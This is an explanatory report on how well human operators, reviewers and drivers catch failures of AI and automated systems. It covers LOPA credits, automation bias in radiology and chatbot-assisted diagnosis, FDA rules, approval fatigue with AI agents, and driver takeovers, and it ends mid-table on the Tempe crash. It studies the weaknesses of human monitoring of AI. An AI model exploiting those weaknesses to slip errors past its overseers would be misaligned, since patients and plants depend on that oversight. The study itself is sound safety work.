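| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

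A SIL applies to a complete function, from sensor to valve, and depends on maintenance. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives the usual approximation for the failure probability, which is the yearly rate of hidden dangerous faults multiplied by half the interval between tests. The interval is halved because a fault that appears at a random moment stays hidden for half of it on average. A trip that develops such a fault once in 50 years and is tested every year has a failure probability of 0.02 × ½, or 0.01. Testing it every six months would halve that.

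### How much credit an operator earns

Layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, combines these numbers. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of the fault that starts the trouble and multiplies it by the probability that each protection layer fails. For the wastewater works, assume that the AI chooses a dangerous dose 0.5 times a year, that the operator misses or mishandles one alarm in ten, and that an automatic trip on the discharge pump fails one time in a hundred:

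0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year

That is one polluting discharge in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year, which is within an illustrative target of 0.001 a year. The target suits a fairly mild accident. Under the British thresholds for grade C, the same frequency would be five times the limit above which the risk is intolerable.

The 0.5 is an assumption too, and companies cannot make it as small as they like. Chambers notes that IEC 61511 does not let an analyst assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). A supplier that says its dosing AI fails once in 1,000 years would have to build and assess it as a safety system before an analyst could use that figure.

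The operator's failure probability of 0.1 is largely a convention. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes in its guidance on control systems that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten. HSE thinks exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, but no lower. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk must treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment as a safety system under IEC 61511. The Process Safety Leadership Group also supports limiting any function that relies on an operator's response to below SIL 2.

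Not all companies follow this. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some gave alarms no credit in LOPA, while others claimed a hundredfold risk reduction. An International Society of Automation article (ISA, 2016) points out that engineers can only estimate human performance, not calculate it, and questions whether a designer could confidently assume that an operator would fail only once in 100 alarms.

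Even a tenfold credit has conditions. A layer must be effective, independent and auditable. The Process Safety Leadership Group spells out what this means for alarms:

- an operator is always present, has enough time, and has practised a written response;
- the alarm has high priority and stands out from the others;
- the sensor and the means of shutting down are independent of the original fault and of the other layers;
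- the company keeps checking that people still perform as it assumed.

The last of these is harder for operators than for valves. An engineer can test a valve by tripping it and measuring the result, but Chambers says it is hard to establish whether operators keep the reliability first estimated for them. The wastewater operator could meet every condition on the day the system opens and, after three uneventful years with the AI, no longer meet the condition about practice. Chambers also warns that attention to the reliability estimate can distract engineers from finding barriers against the errors they have identified.

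### When the operator and the AI fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the factory saves money by connecting the operator's alarm to the acidity meter that the AI uses. If the meter sticks at a normal reading, the AI adds too little alkali and the alarm stays silent. The operator, however alert, has no reason to act. For this fault the operator's probability of failure rises from 0.1 to 1:

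0.5 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year

The result is one discharge in 200 years, five times the target rate. If the trip also used the same meter, its term would become 1 too, and the factory could expect a discharge every two years despite appearing to have two safeguards.

This assumes that all the AI's failures come from the meter. More realistically, the operator cannot see a share *p* of the failures and misses one in ten of the rest. The operator's overall probability of failure is then *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*). With the other numbers unchanged, the works meets its target only if *p* is at most one in nine.

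At Buncefield, the alarms took their levels from the same gauge the staff used, as an accident diagram from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) shows. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into a tank that had this gauge and a separate switch meant to stop the filling automatically. The gauge stuck and the switch was inoperable, so the control room had no warning, according to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*. The gauge had stuck so often before that staff had started timing the filling with alarm clocks.

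Under the rules the industry adopted afterwards, an alarm from a failed gauge cannot be credited as protection against that gauge's failure. Chambers says HSE also rejects the credit if the operator relies on the control system's sensor or has other demands on their time.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. AESIA argues for oversight with the example of a smart insulin pump. A faulty sensor leads the AI to propose a wrong dose, and the patient takes it because no doctor supervised the AI. But a doctor who looked only at the pump's readings would probably find the dose reasonable. The doctor would need a separate blood test to catch the error.

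Sensors are only one link between human and machine failures. A storm can take a dosing model outside its operating conditions and, in the same hour, set off many other alarms in the control room. An analysis can also rely on the same person twice, first to answer an alarm and later to close a manual valve. The COMAH Competent Authority asks why an operator who ignored the alarm would then close the valve.

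When such links exist, a company can remove the link or leave the operator out of the calculation. At the wastewater works, a separate meter for the alarm would restore the original calculation for meter faults. Alternatively, the company could leave the operator out and improve the trip until it fails only once in 500 demands, since 0.5 × 0.002 is 0.001. That requires SIL 2 and, at the fault rate assumed earlier, a test about every ten weeks.

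### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two airliner crashes show the danger of getting the time budget wrong in a safety analysis. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a function called MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated it repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

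Boeing counted on the pilots as a safeguard in its analysis. It assumed they would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds, using a procedure they already knew. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

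In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board identified one reason for the error. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses reproduced the nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the same fault also shook the control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to diagnose the problem among several alarms, some of them false. The fault in a single sensor thus caused the hazard and lengthened the time pilots needed to deal with it, so even a correct estimate of how long pilots take to respond to the movement alone would have been too short.

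The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS, but then reported that they could not trim the aircraft by hand. They had diagnosed the problem correctly but had difficulty acting on it. Boeing's redesign compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act, which reduces the need for a fast response.

### AI failures that raise no alarm

The tenfold credit is for an operator's response to an alarm. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands report that the International Society of Automation defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. An AI can produce a wrong output without triggering an alarm. Whether the credit applies then depends on the output's later effects.

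If an AI failure changes something that an independent instrument measures, it can be fair to credit the operator as a safeguard. The meter in the basin responds to acid whatever the cause, and the operator can close the gate without understanding the AI. An AI failure is then no different from a stuck valve, except that operators lose practice when automation is reliable. The credit therefore requires regular drills.

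Suppose instead that the AI wrongly classifies a batch of solvent-contaminated water as clean and releases it. The solvent may not change the acidity, in which case no meter would react. The operator would have to notice the error on the screen, unprompted, among perhaps hundreds of correct decisions. Operators at fuel depots face a comparable task when they must discover an overflow themselves, and the Process Safety Leadership Group gives no credit there for occasional, ad hoc checks. It accepts that detection is more likely when operators have time formally set aside for checks at fixed intervals, but it wants a written procedure and verification that the checks take place.

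When one person checks another's work, the group also asks how the checker will succeed where the first person failed. If there is no good answer, the company should claim no risk reduction from the check. The question applies well to AI, because an operator who sees only the AI's classification and the data it used has little basis for disagreeing. Smelling the sample or sending it to a laboratory would give the operator new information. The group also says that knowing someone will check can make the first person less careful. Green has a similar worry about agencies that adopt error-prone algorithms.

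An AI's warning that it is uncertain may help on inputs it identifies as difficult, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the warning comes from the component that has failed. When the AI is wrong but its stated confidence is high, it gives no warning, just as an alarm driven by a stuck gauge stays silent. A separate runtime monitor that checks the AI by other means could warn of these failures, provided it doesn't fail on the same inputs.

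Overseers do catch some silent errors, so a company can keep them even though it gives them no credit in the calculation. If the company claims a risk reduction that does not exist, it may install a weaker trip than the hazard needs. *LOPA*, a paper from a chemical engineers' symposium, warns that the method looks simple enough for anyone to use and can lead to the false conclusion that the risk reduction is sufficient.

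The operator's term should therefore start at 1 for failures that raise no alarm. A company can lower it by adding an independent measurement that triggers an alarm when the failure occurs. To lower it without such a measurement, the company needs evidence of how many wrong outputs its own operators catch in time under working conditions.

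## People checking AI output before it takes effect

A human in the loop has to find the AI's mistakes among many correct results, usually without an alarm. Much of the best evidence on how often people catch these mistakes comes from medicine.

### From AI output to clinical decision

When a woman has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, AI software may analyse the image and give a risk score, mark a suspicious area or assign a grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings. A radiologist looks at the image and the AI output, decides whether she needs more tests, and writes a report. Another doctor considers the report along with her symptoms and perhaps a biopsy before treating her. An AI error harms her only if none of these people catches it, but those after the radiologist rely on the report and may never open the image.

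The hospital can choose when the radiologist sees the AI's result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Psychologists call this anchoring. If the radiologist records a judgment before seeing the AI's result, the hospital gets two separate opinions and can see where they differ, but the reading takes longer. Some hospitals also let the AI sort the queue. A scan that the AI wrongly ranks as harmless may then wait for days, even though a radiologist eventually reads every scan.

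Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). An error of commission is following incorrect advice, such as sending a healthy woman for a biopsy because the AI marked a harmless shadow. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, such as missing a tumour that the AI did not mark.

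The wording of a task can lead an AI to leave out a dangerous finding. Kwan Soo Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology scenarios that each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models almost always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings, but did so in only 8 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The scenarios were text built from templates, and one flagship model in the wider study showed little of this effect. People also miss things outside the task they were given. In an experiment Shin cites, 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. A radiologist who checks only what the AI wrote about the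 nodule may therefore miss the same finding as the AI.

### How much a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI processes 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the errors, which is 30, and misses 20. The reviewer also wrongly overrides 3 percent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is 48.5 errors, only slightly fewer than the 50 without a reviewer.

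In general, if *h* is the share of AI errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, the number of errors left is

50 × (1 − *h*) + 950 × *f*

The reviewer reduces the total only if *h* is more than 19 times *f*, because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. Here *h* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.03, a ratio of 20, so the reduction is tiny.

In signal detection theory, *h* and *f* depend on the reviewer's sensitivity and threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. (In medicine, the word also means the share of sick patients that a test detects.) The threshold is how suspicious an output must look before the reviewer overrides it. A reviewer who becomes more cautious lowers the threshold, which catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. To raise sensitivity, the reviewer needs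 more skill, time or information.

The usual model assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of equal width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It equals *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For this reviewer it is 0.25 − (−1.88), or 2.13. At the same sensitivity, the fewest errors remain with a stricter threshold, where the reviewer catches only 38 percent of the AI's errors but spoils only 0.7 percent of its correct outputs.

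| AI errors in 1,000 cases | Share of errors caught | Share of correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 3% | 20 + 28.5 = 48.5 |
| 50 | 38% | 0.7% | 31 + 7 = 38 |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | 4 + 29.7 = 33.7 |

In the last row, the AI improves and the reviewer stays the same. The AI alone would make 10 errors, and adding the reviewer more than triples that number. In practice, reviewers often get worse as the AI improves. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

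Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful, but often they are not. If a spoiled output means an unnecessary scan and a missed error means an untreated tumour, the first reviewer in the table is worth having, despite barely changing the total number of errors. To choose a good threshold, a hospital therefore has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more tumour.

### Experiments with knee scans and mammograms

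Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals diagnose tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order. Their average accuracy was 87.2 percent without the AI and 96.4 percent with it.

The AI alone was right on about 91 percent of the scans, and clinicians using it did better than either the AI or clinicians alone. When the AI was wrong, they still reached the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, and when it was right, they made a wrong diagnosis less than 1 percent of the time. This is a much better ratio than in the worked example. Clinicians using the AI made about 36 errors per 1,000 readings, compared with about 91 for the AI alone.

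Automation bias was still common. The clinicians made 290 errors when using the AI, and in 132 of these (45.5 percent) the AI was wrong and the same clinician had been right without it. This share probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In 0.8 percent of all readings, for example, clinicians went from wrong to right even though the AI was wrong. All 20 clinicians who were interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

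An earlier experiment on mammograms had more worrying results. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with BI-RADS grades that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had actually chosen the grades, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists coped better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent. However, a real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time would probably not stay in use for long.

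Whether people and AI do better together depends partly on which of them is better alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since. In *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* (2026), de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues found that AI and radiologists were about equally accurate at diagnosing knee ligament tears. Vaccaro's results suggest that if AI becomes better than people at a task, an ordinary reviewer will increasingly make good outputs worse.

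### Doctors who consult chatbots

A language model gives a fluent argument rather than the score or mark that a radiology AI usually gives. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

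Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The share who put the correct diagnosis first was 90.5 percent in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages include the three cases without errors, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. Consulting the chatbot was also optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did.

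Wrong advice may mislead people even when it doesn't come from a machine. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays about 40 percent less accurately with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague. A hospital would then have reason to worry about any confident second opinion, although one AI can give the same wrong advice to thousands of doctors.

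Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, describes a trial in which physicians with access to a language model scored 76 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored much higher than either group.

### Screening programmes where readers with AI did better

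Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the AI is wrong, but the balance of good and bad effects matters more to patients, and a trial in a working screening programme can measure it. The largest randomised trial of this kind is Sweden's MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram, marked suspicious areas, and assigned most mammograms to one radiologist and the highest-scoring ones to two.

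Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings with AI. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so detecting more is not enough by itself. In January 2026, Kristina Lång's team at Lund University therefore reported interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds and which a radiologist may have missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI did no worse, which is what it was designed to test.

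In Germany, the PRAIM study followed about 463,000 women whose radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, although the comparison was not randomised. The software had a safety net that prompted radiologists to look again if they judged a mammogram normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The warnings appeared after the radiologist's own judgment, so anchoring could not have affected the first reading.

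The screening results are consistent with Dratsch's. A radiologist may make some errors by following the AI and still do better overall, if the AI points out many more tumours that the radiologist would have missed. This works best when the radiologist and the AI make different mistakes.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer's sensitivity depends on skill, which can fade when the AI does most of the work. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland where 19 experienced doctors had started using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

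If the AI caused that fall, a few months of using it made experienced doctors markedly worse at working without it. But the study was observational, so the fall may have had other causes. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients examined without AI may also have differed between the two periods. Nobody has yet shown whether the loss grows, levels off or disappears with practice.

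The result fits Bainbridge's argument about operators who no longer practise. It also creates a problem for trials, because a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors in the first month may catch fewer after two years. Hospitals could set aside some sessions without AI to preserve and measure reviewers' skill. Patients in those sessions would lose the AI's help, which is hard to justify where the AI clearly finds more cancers. Practising on old scans with known answers avoids this problem, though no patient's care depends on how those scans are read.

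### Do the remedies work?

Researchers have proposed many more remedies than they have tested. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, reports that those reviews mostly recommend remedies without pooling evidence on whether the remedies work.

Asking reviewers to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's reduces anchoring, but it also makes them more attached to their own answer. In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This suggests that answering first made them less willing to accept the AI's answers in general, rather than better at telling which were correct. That helps if reviewers accept too many of the AI's answers and harms if they already reject too many. A third person could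 settle disagreements between the reviewer and the AI, but the radiologists who answered first were less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Explaining an AI's predictions to the people who check them has helped less than many people hoped. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan gave some clinicians predictions from a deliberately biased AI, along with images highlighting what had influenced it. The highlights should have exposed the bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, biased predictions lowered accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about 9 with them. Explanations help only if readers have the time and knowledge to notice when they are bad.

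Displays of uncertainty show more promise when they distinguish between cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light is a separate check because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence in itself. It may work less well on real errors than on planted ones, because all the models could make the same mistake.

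The clinicians in the knee study also saw a confidence level, and the researchers had warned them about relying on the AI when it was low, but this did not prevent automation bias. The researchers found a range of uncertain AI outputs in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated that hiding the AI's answer in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7 percent. They calculated this from the same readings they used to find the range, so a test with new clinicians might show a smaller effect. Simulations in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* suggest that hiding answers helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing all of them is preferable when the AI is better.

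Training is probably useful but clearly not enough. Vicente and Matute (2026) found that warning people about AI errors reduces how much they adopt an AI's bias. But the 44 physicians in Pakistan still did much worse with bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

The reason to limit workload is that nobody can check a result properly without enough time. In the knee study, specialists spent about the same time per scan with the AI as without it, while non-specialist clinicians went from 16.1 seconds to 8.9. The non-specialists also became much more accurate, so they were not necessarily being careless, but they had little time to notice a wrong answer. None of these experiments tested a limit on cases per hour. Such a limit would also reduce the savings for which many hospitals buy AI. MASAI saved time by having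 fewer people read each low-risk mammogram, without asking anyone to read faster.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if the doctors can check its advice for themselves. The software must meet all four conditions that Congress set in 2016. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines. It must support recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must let that professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

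In its current interpretation, dated 29 January 2026, FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who should use the software and for which patients, what inputs it needs, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies, and by explaining in plain language how it works. The output should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure could qualify if it shows which guideline it used and how the patient fits the criteria.

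Software for urgent decisions also fails FDA's fourth condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. In one FDA example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can go unregulated, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA does not define "time critical". Another law firm, Cooley, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that FDA now discusses automation bias under this condition.

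The AI in the knee and mammogram studies analyses images, so it would remain a regulated device however well a doctor could check it. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results might not be regulated as a device. The FDA has said it will not enforce device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is convenient for doctors but gives them less to compare than a list.

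The test's weakness is that it concerns only what the software is intended to enable. FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it does not generally ask them to show that doctors catch wrong recommendations. The physicians in Pakistan had the facts of each case, more than 12 minutes to review it and other resources to consult, and many still followed bad advice. Software could therefore pass the test and escape FDA review because a human checks its output, even if that check works poorly.

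Regulating an AI tool as a medical device does not guarantee good evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about how to regulate devices that use generative AI. The paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Chamber supports this approach but wants refinements. PYMNTS reported in *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) that FDA is also considering whether some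 devices should have to demonstrate competence at their clinical tasks. A competence test would measure the AI directly, so safety would depend less on the doctor catching its errors.

### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using other software or equipment. Its operator can require it to ask a person before each important action, such as opening a valve or restarting a pump. The person then checks a proposed action instead of a diagnosis, and often has less information to check it against.

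Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. The agent also produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to people who oversee agents. Much of their evidence comes from programmers and office work, so it is uncertain how strongly it applies to control rooms, though the problem is familiar there.

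Checking each request separately can miss the earlier error that led to a failure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. The typical error entered about 18 percent of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88 percent of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, and the tasks involved software and web searches, not machinery.

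The same pattern would be dangerous in a factory. Suppose an agent misreads a maintenance record and concludes that tank A is ready for use, although a worker is still cleaning it. An hour later, the agent requests approval to open the tank's filling valve. The request fits the agent's plan, so a supervisor who reads only the plan will probably approve it. The supervisor could catch the error if the approval screen showed the tank's current work permit, taken directly from the permit system rather than from the agent's summary.

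The time needed for such checks grows with the number of agents. If each agent makes 12 requests an hour and a proper check takes two minutes, checking one agent's requests takes 24 minutes of a supervisor's hour and checking two agents' requests takes 48. Three agents would require 72 minutes of checking per hour, more than one supervisor can do. With 20 agents, the supervisor would have 15 seconds per request.

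The supervisor has even more work if the agents share equipment. One agent may ask to close a cooling valve while another asks to start the machine that depends on it. These requests may be safe separately but not together. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and the supervisor would have to know which agents can interfere with each other.

A factory can reduce the supervisor's load by requiring approval only for actions that could cause harm or would be hard to undo. If one request in 20 meets that test, the supervisor of 20 agents gets 12 requests an hour and has five minutes for each. But somebody has to identify these actions correctly. If the agent itself decides which actions are harmless, the mistake about tank A could also lead it to open the valve without asking.

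## People supervising a system that acts by itself

An automated car adjusts its steering many times a second, so nobody could approve each movement. The person in the driver's seat is "on the loop", which means they watch the car drive and are ready to take over. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from road vehicles, because many drivers already do it every day and researchers have timed thousands of volunteers taking over.

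### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the person and the system divide the work.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who responds when the automation can't cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, with help on either steering or speed | Person | Person |
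| 2 | System | Person | Person, perhaps without a warning |
| 3 | System, in set conditions | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

For the driver, the biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road throughout and notice any mistake the car makes. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car signals them to. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, Level 2 depends on error detection and Level 3 on handover. At Level 4, the car handles its own failures, usually by stopping, so its passengers could sleep.

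A car with a higher level of automation can be less capable than one with a lower level. Tesla's supervised system drives through city traffic but is Level 2, because the driver has to watch it. A Level 3 system that only follows its lane in a motorway traffic jam can do much less.

### What happens in a takeover

Suppose a Level 3 car travelling at 130 km/h detects roadworks it cannot handle and asks the driver, who is reading a phone, to take over. The driver hears the request, looks up, works out what is happening and chooses whether to brake or change lane. The driver then puts the phone down, moves hands and feet to the controls, and acts. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same stages. It measures takeover time from the request, or from the critical event if the car makes no request, until the driver brakes,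 steers or presses a button.

A meta-analysis combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Across 520 experimental conditions, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Some of the variation in takeover times has practical causes. Drivers holding a device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over than those who were not. In the few studies that compared kinds of request, adding a sound or vibration made drivers about 1.4 seconds faster than a visual signal alone. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they took over. Experiments that repeat the exercise may therefore underestimate how long a car owner would take after months without a request.

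Drivers with a larger time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to resume control, which is not necessarily bad because they may use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into a driving position. In some experiments, drivers under time pressure took over quickly but then braked or steered dangerously hard.

These studies measure the time until the driver first acts, which may be before the driver understands the scene. In 2017, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed people animated traffic scenes lasting from 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct where the other cars were. The reconstructions improved with viewing time up to 7 to 12 seconds, and judgments of the other cars' speeds kept improving beyond that. Natasha Merat's team at the University of Leeds also found, in a 2014 simulator experiment, that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

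A mean takeover time is also a poor measure of how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the ones most likely to crash. For example, 1,000 drivers of one car might all take over in 3 seconds, while in a second car 990 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and 10 need 15 seconds. The second car has the lower mean, at 2.6 seconds, but if both cars warn their drivers 7 seconds before a collision, ten drivers of the second car will crash and none of the first car's will.

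Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and decline to derive a safe time budget from their data. They found that in conditions where drivers took longer to respond on average, response times also varied more. The mean is therefore some guide to slow responses, but it can't be used to estimate how often a driver will be asleep. The averages exclude drivers who never responded, and only 5 of the 129 studies used real cars.

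### Attention fades when the automation works well

The driver of a car with Level 2 automation has to notice that something is wrong before they can take over. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do flight-simulator tasks while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People seem to learn to stop checking automation that behaves the same way for a long time.

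Studies of drivers on public roads show something similar. In 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT analysed 290 occasions when Tesla drivers switched off Autopilot, the company's older Level 2 system. The drivers looked away from the road more before switching it off than afterwards. In a 2024 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove with it for a month and received nearly 3,900 attention warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. After the first week, fewer warnings escalated, apparently because the drivers had learned what the system required, but they spent more time on other activities.

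Drivers supervising an automated car may fail to prevent a crash even when they are watching the road. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, and the car did not brake for it. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 of them hit the obstacle while looking at it. Some had expected the car to deal with it. The obstacles were a balloon car and a rubbish bag, so a few drivers might have reacted sooner to something more dangerous. A camera that checked only gaze would still have classified the 21 drivers as attentive.

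### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the car's driving system for Level 4, but it was still under development, so an operator in the driver's seat had to watch it as closely as a Level 2 driver would. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video of the operator.

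| Seconds before impact | The automated system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Classifies her as a stationary vehicle | Looking down |
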